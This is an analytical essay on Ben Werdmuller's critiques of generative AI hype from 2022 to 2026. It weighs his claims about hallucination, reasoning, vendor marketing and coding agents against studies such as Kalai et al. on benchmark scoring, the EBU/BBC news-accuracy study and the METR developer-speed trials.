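# Ben Werdmuller's critique of generative AI hype and industry claims

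## Who Ben Werdmuller is and how his view of AI changed, 2022 to 2026

Ben Werdmuller is a software developer and blogger who has spent much of his career building technology for journalists and online communities. Since 2022 he has used his personal site, Werd I/O, to dispute companies' claims about generative AI, software that produces text, images, code or other content in response to a prompt. He thinks the products make things up in ways their makers cannot easily fix, and that the companies greatly oversell them and profit from writing they never paid for. He also uses the tools he criticizes, and in 2026 he wrote that they had become good at one job, writing software.

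Werdmuller began in 1995 with websites for local news, as he recounts in *About Ben Werdmuller*. He then built Elgg, an open-source social networking platform, which means anyone may read, run and change its code. Elgg had no outside funding, but ProPublica's profile of him lists Oxfam, Greenpeace and several national governments among the platform's users. In 2014 he described a later platform, Known, as "an open source social CMS" (a CMS is software for running a website). He also worked as an investor at Matter, an accelerator for young media companies.

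In March 2022, The 19th, a nonprofit newsroom that covers gender, politics and policy, welcomed Werdmuller as its first chief technology officer. He then became senior director of technology at ProPublica, an investigative newsroom. The conference organizer PublicSpaces lists a Stanford University fellowship as his next step.

Werdmuller's newsroom jobs are relevant to his views on AI because they made him a customer of technology companies. A technology chief at a nonprofit decides which software colleagues will use, pays for it out of a tight budget, and has to explain himself if a source's details leak. In December 2022 he published *Assessing the teams behind products and technologies*, a list of questions he was asking about companies whose products The 19th might buy. They included whether a company had misused personal information, whether its terms of service let it work with hateful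 groups, and whether its data center ran on renewable energy. The list doesn't mention AI, but he took the same approach in his 2025 guide, *Evaluating AI*, which assessed the vendors (his usual word for companies that sell AI models or services built on them) before the technology. By then, he wrote, managers and board members had also heard the vendors' message and were asking their staff what the organization was doing about AI.

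A newsroom that holds confidential material and has little money to waste will judge a risky product more harshly than, say, a marketing agency would, and Werdmuller's judgments of what is worth buying reflect that stricter standard.

### Essays, link posts and a few terms

Werdmuller writes essays, which argue a case in his own words, and much shorter link posts, which contain a headline, a quotation from someone else's article, and sometimes a comment. It is easy to mistake other people's words in the link posts for his. For instance, his May 2023 post titled *ChatGPT is not 'artificial intelligence.' It's theft* takes its headline from an article in the Catholic magazine *America* and contains only a quotation from that article.

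Both kinds of post use the same terms. Developers train a large language model (LLM) on large amounts of text to predict what comes next; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. "Stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. They used it for language models, which in their view recombine word patterns without understanding them ("stochastic" means governed by chance). The phrase is as much a judgment as a definition, and many researchers dispute it. Werdmuller used it without reservation in a 2023 essay, *An AI capitalism primer*.

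### 2022: spam, with exceptions

Werdmuller wrote only a handful of posts about AI in 2022, too few to support strong conclusions about his views. His blog that autumn was mostly about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and alternatives to the site.

The earliest and strangest post, *AI-written blog posts are spam* (March 2022), is a short attack on machine-written articles for being mediocre and lacking emotion. Readers learn in the last line that an AI writing tool wrote the entire post, so its complaints aren't evidence of what Werdmuller thought. The writing is oddly bad. It gives advice on how to create "content that converts" and warns about fake news, then immediately assures readers that nobody believes fake news anyway. The narrator has apparently spent the past year writing popular articles on Medium and has come to resent it. Werdmuller did choose to publish the post, however. He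 had evidently tried the tools months before ChatGPT existed and thought the output poor enough to show what was wrong with it.

His own argument came on December 5, five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Werdmuller, in *Fingerprinting AI to prevent spam*, offered a hypothesis that he said he would love to see disproved: the only real market for long AI-written text on the web was spam. The reasoning is economic. Spammers make money by tricking people into looking at ads or buying ebooks, and the speed of human writers had always limited how much they could put out. With a text generator the limit becomes computing power, which anyone can rent. He wanted search engines, email providers and online stores to detect such text and rank it lower. False positives did not trouble him much, since prose that reads like a model's output was in his view no great loss. (That is hard on people who write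 plainly, or in a second language.)

Four days later he was less enthusiastic about detecting AI writing. In a reply to Medium that he republished as *AI-generated content on Medium*, he wrote that nobody could yet identify it accurately, and that the site should simply stop recommending poor work. His biggest request was for a way to keep his own writing out of AI systems, like robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated crawlers should skip. He returned to this grievance about training data throughout his later essays.

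Neither post is hostile to the technology itself. In the first, he called DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, a great drafting tool and said he was using it in his creative work. In the second, he suggested that Medium might build its own AI tool to ask amateur writers interesting questions and help them produce fuller original work.

In November 2022, Werdmuller quoted a passage about a workshop in which writers tried Wordcraft, an AI writing tool from Google. According to the passage, a model of this kind favors stock characters and plots and cannot get past the biases in its data, because it learns from text that its developers scraped from the internet at one moment. The poet and programmer Allison Parrish described this as AI being inherently conservative. This fits what Werdmuller later wrote about AI, but he added no comment, so the link proves little about his view at the time. In his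 reading list for that month, the only word of his own under the AI heading is "Amazing", which follows an article about using an image generator to picture an abandoned, overgrown Seattle.

### 2023: a year of links

In 2023 Werdmuller began linking to articles about AI much more often. At first, most of these posts only quoted the article. In one run of 23 from the spring and early summer, 21 contain only quotations, and the other two each add a quip. Recurring subjects include low pay for the contractors who label training data, chatbots that give harmful advice, invented newspaper articles, and publishers who stand to lose readers to machine-written answers. Early in the year he quoted a warning that CNET, the technology news site, had paved the way for a flood of "bot-generated garbage".

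A selection like this is decent evidence of what he was reading and which harms he thought worth passing on, but poor evidence that he agreed with what he linked to. Not all of it was bad news. In January Werdmuller quoted an article on how OpenAI's researchers had been surprised to find that larger models could learn entirely new behaviors, such as following instructions in plain English. He also sometimes linked to things he disliked. The security expert Bruce Schneier backed an "AI dividend", a scheme for AI companies to pay the public for the use of its data. If Werdmuller had posted only a quotation, a reader might well have thought he agreed, but he wrote that he respected Schneier and hated the proposal, partly because it left out people outside the United States.

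From about July 2023 he added a sentence or two of his own much more often, which makes his position easier to see. In September he called LLMs a magic trick, useful for superficial tasks but nowhere near able to replace a trained medical professional. The same month, when OpenAI announced a new image generator, DALL·E 3, he wrote that it looked "completely like magic" and that the implications were enormous. That autumn he also said that his critical pieces on AI led people to unsubscribe from his newsletter, which is slight evidence that he wasn't playing to his audience.

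### The comparison with blockchains

Werdmuller's fullest statement of his outlook in this period is *AI is not a paradigm shift. But it could be useful*, from September 2023. It starts with non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which use a blockchain (a shared public ledger) to mark one copy of a digital item as unique so that people can trade it. For a while, buyers paid thousands of dollars for NFTs of cartoon apes, but by 2023, Werdmuller noted, 95% of NFTs were worthless.

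He saw this as a clear example of the hype cycle, a curve that the research firm Gartner popularized. A breakthrough excites people, a market frenzy follows, the grand promises fail, interest collapses into a "trough of disillusionment", and the technology eventually finds a smaller use that lasts. He put crypto in the trough and AI at the top of the curve.

Werdmuller saw some value in both crypto and AI. He argued that crypto had left behind software that lets people identify themselves to a website with one click, a refuge for savers in countries whose currency was tumbling, and a much wider audience for the idea of systems that users run together. He thought AI would leave something useful too. He had used it to suggest new angles on a piece of writing and ways to code a function, and "again and again" to finish a line of code or a sentence. He did not use it to write his prose, because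 it produced "mediocre porridge-writing". He scorned people who expected a higher consciousness or a replacement for poets and neurosurgeons. He thought the software was best understood as a really advanced auto-complete, and that anyone who claimed more was trying to sell something.

He then predicted that in a few years AI would crash, valuations would fall and some companies would go out of business, after which the technology would settle into a "mainstream, but not dominant" place. He told readers to call him out if he was wrong.

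The analogy assumes that the technology stays the same while opinion about it rises and falls. That was more or less true of NFTs, but language models kept changing. Werdmuller writes in *Good vibes, bad vendors*, his 2026 essay on coding, that within about six months the tools went from needing constant supervision to working. A curve of expectations can't predict how good a technology will get. The financial half of the forecast is a separate matter, since companies can go bankrupt selling something that works, as many did in the dot-com crash.

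In December 2023, Werdmuller commented in *AI, and everything else* on a presentation by the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who had compared AI hype with crypto hype. Werdmuller wrote that the comparison "reveals how different they actually are". He did not say what the differences were, but he objected that Evans had left out the ethical issues.

Four months later, in April 2024, Werdmuller seemed to swing back. In *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, he linked to an essay of the same name by Molly White, a software engineer and writer known for criticizing cryptocurrency. White wrote that her feelings about AI were pretty similar to her feelings about blockchains. Both do a poor job of much of what people try to do with them, neither can do what its creators say it one day might, and much of what they do well may not benefit anyone much. Werdmuller endorsed "every single point"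 in the essay and recommended it to colleagues who were thinking of building LLMs deeply into their work because of the hype cycle alone. He also said he found AI useful for proofreading.

The December and April remarks are compatible. Werdmuller sees AI and NFTs as alike mainly in how people sell and buy them. In the NFT essay, he wrote that executives panic about missing a paradigm shift and chase it like three-year-olds chasing a soccer ball. The difference for him is presumably in how useful they are, since he could name only a few leftovers from years of crypto but was already using AI for ordinary writing and programming. He never spelled this out, but it would explain how he could put AI on the same curve as NFTs and still keep using it.

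### From economics to coding

At about the same time as the NFT essay, in *An AI capitalism primer*, he turned from whether AI works to who gets paid for it. In the summer of 2025 he turned his views into practical advice for organizations in *Evaluating AI*, which dismisses the fear of being left behind as marketing but accepts AI as one of an organization's possible tools. In 2026, after new models came out that February, he wrote in *Good vibes, bad vendors* that AI coding works, dropping one of his long-standing doubts but keeping his objections to the companies that sell it. Those objections had not softened by October 28, 2026, when he published a post about how much ChatGPT knows about its users, with a headline predicting that it "will not be a good steward of that power".

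## Reliability: his claims that models do not reason and will always make things up

Much of Werdmuller's advice about AI depends on a technical argument spread across two essays. He argues that because a language model predicts likely text, it doesn't reason or understand, and so will sometimes make things up. Its confident tone and lack of sources hide the mistakes. He concludes that a person has to stay in control of any work that involves AI, and that readers should probably never see its output directly.

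In *An AI capitalism primer* (2023), Werdmuller described asking ChatGPT for a limerick about himself. He thought the result pretty clever, but explained that the model had just calculated the most likely next word each time. He concluded that such models do not understand what they are saying and have "no ability to reason". Two years later, in *Evaluating AI*, he used this to explain their mistakes. He wrote that models are often "terribly wrong" because they are "predictive models rather than brains that reason", and that hallucinations are "an inherent by-product of the technology itself" that nobody can easily fix.

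Werdmuller thought models can be wildly wrong, though not all the time, and that their wrong answers come in the same assured tone as their right ones. So he wanted people to be fully in control of the process, which requires more of them than the usual "human in the loop". He stated his rule about readers more tentatively, beginning with "I also tend to think", and he was content to let AI tools summarize things for his own use.

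Even if models don't reason, it doesn't follow that they must make things up. A pocket calculator understands nothing but gets its sums right, and people who can reason still misremember things. Werdmuller's practical advice could also be sound even if models do reason.

### The Arc Search test

In January 2024, Werdmuller tried Arc Search, a mobile app from the Browser Company that read some web pages and built a new one containing the answer, rather than returning a list of links as most search engines do. He recounts in *Stripping the web of its humanity* that he searched for himself and got a photograph of his friend Tantek Çelik. The app also gave his job as chief technology officer of The 19th, which he had left almost a year earlier, and called him a contributor to the newsroom, though he described himself as "a web developer who blogs".

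An ordinary results page would have let a reader spot the first two errors, because it keeps each fact attached to the page it came from. The photograph would have led to a page about Çelik, and the job title to pages that were visibly old. Arc Search put both on one page as plain fact. It offered three links further down but didn't connect them to particular claims, so a reader couldn't tell where the job title came from or how old it was.

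Werdmuller also asked the app whom to follow in technology, and it suggested Elon Musk. When he asked about AI, it listed the usual influencers and left out Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, two critics of the industry who would have been his first choices. He accepted that every source has a point of view, but he was bothered by losing the clues that help a reader identify it.

The test was one man trying one app, and the errors don't look much like inventions. He had held the job, and the photograph was a real one of someone in his circle. A program without a language model could have made the same mix-up. The test is good evidence that an answer without sources hides mistakes, but it is weak evidence on whether predicting text causes them.

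Mike Caulfield, who writes about how people judge information online, proposed a rule for chatbots in *The Atlantic*, "no answers from nowhere", which Werdmuller welcomed in May 2025. Caulfield argued that a chatbot should give people a map of what is known and what others think, whereas today's products behave more like an opinionated friend. In *AI Is Not Your Friend*, Werdmuller (2025) added that an AI that supplies more context is "less likely to mislead you". This concedes that better design can make a chatbot safer even if the underlying model stays the same. How much safer depends on whether people look at the sources, and only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

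Links can't fix every problem, because a summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. The IT strategist Gerben Wierda claimed in 2024 that ChatGPT only shortens texts rather than summarizing them. Werdmuller (2024), in *When ChatGPT summarises, it actually does nothing of the kind*, agreed that the distinction mattered and compared the result to an easy-reader version "with the odd error here and there". He warned that if newsrooms used AI to write the takeaways for their articles, there was a "huge chance" it would miss the main points. He offered no measurements, and a 2024 judgment of ChatGPT is weak evidence about 2026 models.

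The same year, he linked to *Anti-scale*, an essay by Tyler Fisher, who by then held Werdmuller's old job at The 19th. Fisher wrote that a technology "prone to making up facts" was obviously a bad fit for journalism. Werdmuller commented instead that AI was an existential risk to the news industry, and that newsrooms were following hype when they should have been building what their communities needed.

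### Can models reason?

By late 2026, the claim that models have "no ability to reason" was very hard to defend. AI had helped to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed, and to make progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites both as computer-checked work. Lean, the program that checked the first, accepts a proof only if every step follows logically from the previous ones, so it rejects text that merely sounds right.

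A defender of Werdmuller could reply that people guided this work and that the checker, not the model, made it reliable. This is partly right, since a model may produce many bad attempts before one passes. But a checker can only reject wrong steps, so a person or a model still has to find the right ones. When a model contributes correct steps to a proof that no one had written before, it is doing what people normally call reasoning. If one reserves that word for conscious understanding, a newsroom can no longer use the claim that models do not reason to judge whether an answer is likely to be correct.

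The original argument went wrong by treating text prediction and working through a problem as alternatives, when a model can work through a problem by predicting the next piece of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a much smaller example. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1 also produces text piece by piece, but it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It went through the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

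R1 was already available when Werdmuller wrote *Evaluating AI*. By April 2026 he had softened his wording, writing in a comment on *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* that AI "can't reason particularly well". He didn't present this as a change of mind, but it is a different claim and much easier to defend.

### Must they make things up?

Kalai and colleagues also give the best case against the idea that hallucination is inherent in the technology. Three of the four work at OpenAI, which has an interest in the problem being fixable, though their argument is unflattering to the industry. They divide model training into two stages and find a different cause of error in each.

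In the first stage, developers fit a "base model" to a huge body of text. Some facts in that text follow no pattern. For instance, a model can't work out a person's birthday from their name, so it can only learn the birthday from the text. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthday facts wrong, even if every sentence it learned from was true. This is because the share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of the share that never appear.

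The general result is that, apart from small correction terms, a base model produces errors at a rate at least twice that at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. Two of the same researchers, Kalai and Vempala, had argued in an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), that models that are good at predicting text should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. This is the closest thing to a proof of Werdmuller's "inherent by-product" claim.

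People don't normally use base models, however. In the second stage, developers train the model further to make it helpful and accurate, and they measure their progress with tests. Most of those tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and each can answer 60 of them without guessing. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 40. The second guesses at all 40 and gets 10 right and 30 wrong. Under the usual scoring, the second wins by 70 points to 60, although it has made 30 false statements and the first has made none. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. A wrong answer would lose one point if the instructions say to answer only when more than 50% confident,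 and nine points if the threshold is 90%.

| Scoring rule | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for wrong answers | 60 | 70 |
| One point off for each wrong answer | 60 | 40 |
| Nine points off for each wrong answer | 60 | −200 |

Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, but their proof that a system can avoid them is a little too easy. They describe a program that uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for anything those can't answer. It would never hallucinate, but few people would pay for it. The practical difficulty is building a model that abstains when it should and still answers most questions.

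On this evidence, Werdmuller was wrong about the cause but mostly right that the problem is hard to fix. Kalai and colleagues' analysis doesn't depend on next-word prediction, and they point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time. Calling the problem "inherent" is too strong for a finished product. But Kalai and colleagues call further progress "an uphill battle" because developers compete on tests that reward guessing, which is close to his statement that nobody can easily fix the problem. Their explanation also fits his wider critique, since they put some of the blame on what companies choose to reward.

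### How often the answers are wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* shows how uneven the best models still were in November 2026. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, wrote 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants and tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to about 86% when they had to answer a whole family correctly on repeated tries.

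Each family started with a question that at least one of five recent models had failed, so those numbers don't measure how often models fail in general. And 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which has little to do with invented facts. The result still supports Werdmuller's warning that models "can be wildly wrong". The five best models could solve every family when given four tries, but they didn't do so consistently, so a single good answer is weak evidence that a model is reliable.

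Errors were far more common on news, which matters most to Werdmuller. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News integrity in AI assistants*, a study of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers to questions about current events, in 14 languages, for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%.

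The 20% figure is closer to a hallucination rate than the 45% figure, though it also includes outdated information. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* notes that Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sources. The assistants were also improving. In a like-for-like comparison using only the BBC's results, the EBU found that the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% since an earlier BBC study. It is hard to blame a fixed property of the technology for an error rate that falls that fast, but 37% is still far too high for a newsroom.

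Chatbots did better in smaller tests from 2026. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several of them the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports reliable answers to many of the questions, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive ones. Some presented outdated information as current, as Arc Search had, or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

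A test from August 2026 counts against Werdmuller's preference for ordinary search. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on false claims from China, Iran and Russia to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots were better than the search engines at avoiding such falsehoods. A list of links shows where a claim comes from, but that is little help to a reader who doesn't recognize a propaganda site. However, the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*), and they are the format most like Arc Search.

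### A person in control

Errors at these rates justify having a person check the work, but people may not do so. The article behind Werdmuller's "cognitive surrender" post describes experiments in which 1,372 people answered questions with access to an AI tool. They accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. According to *Cognitive Surrender*, an essay on Addy Osmani's website, the researchers, Shaw and Nave, had deliberately made half of the AI's answers wrong, yet participants still became more confident when they had the tool.

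The passage that Werdmuller quotes attributes this to fluent, confident output, as he had in 2025. He added that overworked people take the first answer that looks good enough. The finding confirms the danger he described but weakens his remedy, because a supervisor who accepts most of the errors has little control. He seems to have recognized this, since he told managers to give people the "space, permission, and expectation to think for themselves".

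People who use a model need a way to check its output. Mathematicians can check proofs in Lean, and programmers can run the code, which is one reason coding agents have become more dependable. An editor checking an AI summary of a council meeting has to read the minutes or call someone who was there. Werdmuller's advice is therefore strongest in journalism, whether or not models reason.

His rule about readers is less secure, and he may not follow it himself. About a week after the post on cognitive surrender, in *The user-tailored newsroom*, he praised a demonstration by Burt Herman, from the journalism network Hacks/Hackers. Herman had used "an engine" to turn announcements from the New York mayor's office into a different briefing for each type of reader, such as a renter in Bushwick or a parent in Park Slope. Werdmuller called it "a pretty compelling demo" and imagined feeding it interviews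 and investigations too. He asked where a reader's profile should be kept and how newsrooms would get paid, but not who would check the briefings for mistakes.

Werdmuller doesn't say whether the engine would only select and arrange what people have written or whether a model would write each briefing. The first design would follow the rule. With the second, readers would see AI output directly, in too many versions for an editor to read them all first.

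## Sales claims and real capability, including his change of mind on coding

In August 2023, two years before *Evaluating AI*, Werdmuller described how vendors such as Microsoft were selling AI to news publishers. He was writing about a session at the Online News Association's conference, and called the session "more of a Microsoft sales event than a true discussion". The pitch reminded him of the fast-talking salesman in *The Music Man*, who sells a town band instruments and uniforms and plans to leave before he has to give any lessons.

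Werdmuller argued that the name "AI" made people think of C-3PO, when a fairer comparison was a modern Clippy, the cartoon paperclip that used to offer help in Microsoft Office. He objected that vendors told publishers they were late to adopt AI, although most other industries hadn't widely adopted these products either. He also complained that vendors said little in public about the biases that critics such as Gebru and Buolamwini had warned of, even though those biases could affect how newsrooms reported a story. Vendors wanted to talk about what AI could do for newsrooms, he said, not how newsrooms might cover its effects on everyone else.

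Werdmuller's complaint about lateness was fair, because ChatGPT was nine months old and nobody could have been very late. His complaint about coverage has held up best, because a company that sells AI has a conflict of interest in advising journalists about it, however good the product is. His comparison to Clippy has aged badly, as his own later writing on code shows.

### Two sales arguments

By 2025 Werdmuller had reduced the sales pitch for AI to two arguments, which *Evaluating AI* calls "pure marketing". The first is the FOMO ("fear of missing out") argument that everyone else is using AI, so an organization that doesn't will be left behind. The second is that AI products will become superintelligences, far more capable than people, and remake society.

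Werdmuller thought the FOMO argument was the more dangerous one because it leads buyers to pick a technology first and then look for problems it might solve. He wanted organizations to start with a human problem and then see which tools, possibly including AI, could help. A year earlier, he had read a report on a workshop about AI and journalism where many participants were sure that AI would transform the field but couldn't say how. He called this "the very definition of hype".

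Werdmuller's answer to the superintelligence argument was to judge products by what they can do today. He compared predictions about the future to Elon Musk's promise of trips to Mars in 2024. He had already made a similar point in *An AI capitalism primer* about effective accelerationism, an ideology popular with some investors and founders that favors technical and capitalist progress regardless of the consequences. He called it a "kooky, extreme idea that serves as marketing for existing AI products". He reasoned that if a company is bringing a new form of consciousness into the world, copyright and pollution start to look like small matters.

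He may well be right about how companies use these ideas, but the ideas could still be true. People also predict very capable AI for reasons other than sales. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduced a discussion between two researchers about the chance of an "intelligence explosion" that would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil put it at about 20% and the other guest at more than 50%. These are personal judgments, but both men thought society needed a plan for the possibility.

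Werdmuller has also applied the marketing explanation to warnings and government restrictions. When the Trump administration delayed new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, he worried in *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* that this was "great marketing for these vendors". In November, he wrote in *AI will be able to defeat you, personally, very soon* that claiming AI will end civilization is a great way to make it seem more powerful than it is. If these count as marketing along with the industry's promises, it is hard to think of anything the explanation would exclude. In June he also worried that the government could use a pause to make models repeat its own version of the truth, a more specific concern that didn't depend on anyone's sales strategy.

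Still, his rule works for most purchases. A newsroom choosing a transcription tool has no use for anyone's odds on 2029.

### Amazon's 4,500 developer-years

Claims about present ability can mislead buyers too. In August 2024, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy wrote that the company had used its AI assistant, Amazon Q, to upgrade its software to Java 17, a newer version of a programming language. He said an upgrade that typically took 50 developer-days now took a few hours. He estimated that this had saved 4,500 developer-years and called the number "crazy but, real".

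A figure like 4,500 developer-years comes from multiplying the time saved on each upgrade by the number of upgrades. With about 250 working days in a year, it equals 1,125,000 days, or about 22,500 upgrades at 50 days each. The total depends heavily on the 50-day estimate. If an upgrade really took 25 days by hand, about half of the saving would disappear. The total also depends on whether Amazon would have done all of those upgrades without the tool, since there is no saving on upgrades it would never have started.

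The estimate doesn't show how much work went into building the assistant or how much the new code will cost to maintain. Jassy also credited the upgrades with $260 million a year in efficiency gains, through better security and cheaper infrastructure. But those gains come from running newer Java, so upgrading by hand would eventually have produced them too. A Java upgrade is also a repetitive job with a clear end point, so it is a poor guide to how well AI would design something new.

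Werdmuller first called these "incredible figures" and the savings "obviously real", but he warned that smaller businesses would have to scale them down and that "dumb companies" would use them as an excuse for layoffs. Soon afterwards he linked to a rebuttal by the blogger tante, who pointed out that Amazon sells AI, so its promises of gains are advertising. Werdmuller agreed with tante about maintenance costs and the loss of expertise on a team, and that small companies would be foolish to copy Amazon.

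He never took back his description of the saving as "obviously real", and he didn't have to, since a saving can be real even if the figure given for it is too high. But he had at first accepted a vendor's figure for its own product, which he tells everyone else not to do. The claim may have been easier to like because it was about upgrading Java, a chore he said "absolutely nobody" wants to do.

### "It didn't, and then it did"

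In 2024 Werdmuller also approvingly quoted the programmer Nikhil Suresh's complaint that AI tools weren't yet good enough to help seriously with programming. A year later, in *Evaluating AI*, he called coding agents (tools that plan, write, run and correct software over many steps) "less problematic than many use cases". By New Year's Day 2026 he was writing that one of them, Anthropic's Claude Code, could "transform all of tech". The developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the remark on his blog the next day.

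Werdmuller fully changed his mind in *Good vibes, bad vendors*, where he answered the question of whether AI coding works with "It didn't, and then it did." He published it in early 2026, between that February's model releases and his April post on cognitive surrender.

Six months earlier, he wrote, the models could produce some code but needed a lot of supervision. They made inefficient choices and referred to software libraries that didn't exist. Engineers spent much of their time debugging the results, and there were "essentially no security considerations". Given the right prompt, the February models could often write decent code in one go. Claude Code could start several agents, investigate a problem, draw up a plan and carry it out in a sandbox, closed off from the rest of the computer. People had also learned to use the tools better, such as by writing a detailed specification before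 asking for any code. Werdmuller described himself as a skeptic whose own experiments had felt like magic. He wrote that people could still object to AI for many reasons, but no longer on the grounds that it doesn't work.

The February models probably get too much credit, since his New Year's remark came before them. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quoted that month, wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

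Werdmuller thought senior engineers would get the best results from AI coding tools, because they already spend much of their time deciding what to build and for whom. In his view, a manager or journalist could make a useful prototype but couldn't hand it to engineers as finished software. He thought every piece of code needed a human owner, who would answer for it as if they had typed it, and a second person to review it. Automated tests also had to run before anyone added the code to the main product. He opposed banning the tools, since engineers would use them anyway, but he also opposed forcing engineers to use them.

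Werdmuller worried most about how people learn. Engineers acquire judgment by breaking things and fixing them, and AI now does much of the fixing. If newcomers never build those skills, he asked, "who will train the AI once we are gone?"

Another programmer, Thomas Ptacek, had argued that the skeptics were already wrong in a June 2025 essay that Willison excerpted, *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*. Ptacek complained that some of the smartest people he knew dismissed AI as the next NFT craze and so refused, "out of spite", to use tools that already did some of their work better than they did. He answered worries about bad code by saying that programmers have always been responsible for what they add to a product and that reading other people's code is part of the job.

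Werdmuller's rule about human owners is much the same idea. He and Ptacek disagree more about jobs. Ptacek said programmers had spent decades automating other people's work, so they could hardly object when their own was automated. Werdmuller thought AI tools would move power from individual developers to a few large companies, and that employers would use the threat of replacement to hold down pay.

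Both rely on programmers reading code they didn't write, which is harder than either makes it sound. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Cal Newport describes a senior engineer who had switched entirely to Claude Code by January 2026 and guessed that a week's task now took two days. Months later, features he had built with it had crashed his company's product twice, and his boss had threatened to fire him if it happened again. He went back to writing most of his code by hand. He said that the agent's code looked reasonable and that it was easy to skip checking it properly when everyone was trying to go ten times faster. A reader of Newport's essay had spent days carefully reviewing a fix by Claude and had got it past strict colleagues, but could barely explain it to his manager.

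These are anecdotes, and other readers told Newport that their AI-written products were running fine, though these were mostly new projects that weren't built on years of messy code. Still, the anecdotes suggest that assigning code an owner isn't enough if the owner doesn't understand it.

### Does it make programmers faster?

Werdmuller based "It works" mostly on his own experiments, and programmers can misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025 the research nonprofit METR studied 16 experienced open-source developers as they worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards thought it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it.

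The trial was small, and its developers knew their own code so well that newcomers to the code might have gained more from AI. It also used tools from early 2025, which Werdmuller agrees didn't work well. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and reported early results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but the margins of error included no gain. Many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where it helped most, so the real gain may have been larger.

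In *Good vibes, bad vendors* Werdmuller wrote that an engineer who relied on Claude Code every day was likely to spend hundreds of dollars a week on it. He argued that the gains were smaller than they appeared, and cited a study in *Harvard Business Review*. Its researchers spent eight months observing and interviewing staff at a technology company of about 200 people. Employees with AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into more of the day, which put them at risk of burnout. These findings support Werdmuller's recommendation to limit how much a team takes on, but they are weak evidence that the gains are small, because the researchers had no comparison group and people who take on more work may also finish more of it.

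### Has progress peaked?

Near the end of the same essay, Werdmuller mentioned "some research", without saying which, suggesting that LLM development was bringing diminishing returns and that "we're already past the peak". The remark was odd because he had described tools that went from unreliable to working in six months, and had warned that anything written about LLMs may be out of date within two or three months.

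Returns may still be diminishing, if each improvement takes more resources than the last, but the models were still getting better at programming months after Werdmuller wrote. The programmer George Hotz had also expected the current methods to level off soon, but in *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (2026) he wrote, "In retrospect, that was dumb." He reported that one model often wrote small blocks of code better than he could, and that another beat him at programming graphics chips, which no earlier model had done. A third had directed a group of models to build a server that outperformed anything he could have made in the same time. Hotz is only one programmer, but he was reporting the opposite of what he had expected.

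Werdmuller seems to have dropped the idea as well. In his November 2026 post about the claim that AI will "defeat" people, he wrote that AI "will become more useful" and would be transformative in the way spreadsheets were.

### Who gets left behind?

The other forecast, from *Evaluating AI*, promised readers that "no, you won't be left behind if you don't use AI." The evidence he has linked to since is mostly about companies that relied too heavily on AI. In *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*, he wrote about a survey of 600 human resources staff at organizations that had made layoffs. Among the organizations that had cut jobs because of AI, 32.7% had rehired for between a quarter and half of the roles, and 35.6% for more than half. Werdmuller concluded that AI can't replace the skill, judgment, creativity and taste of real people.

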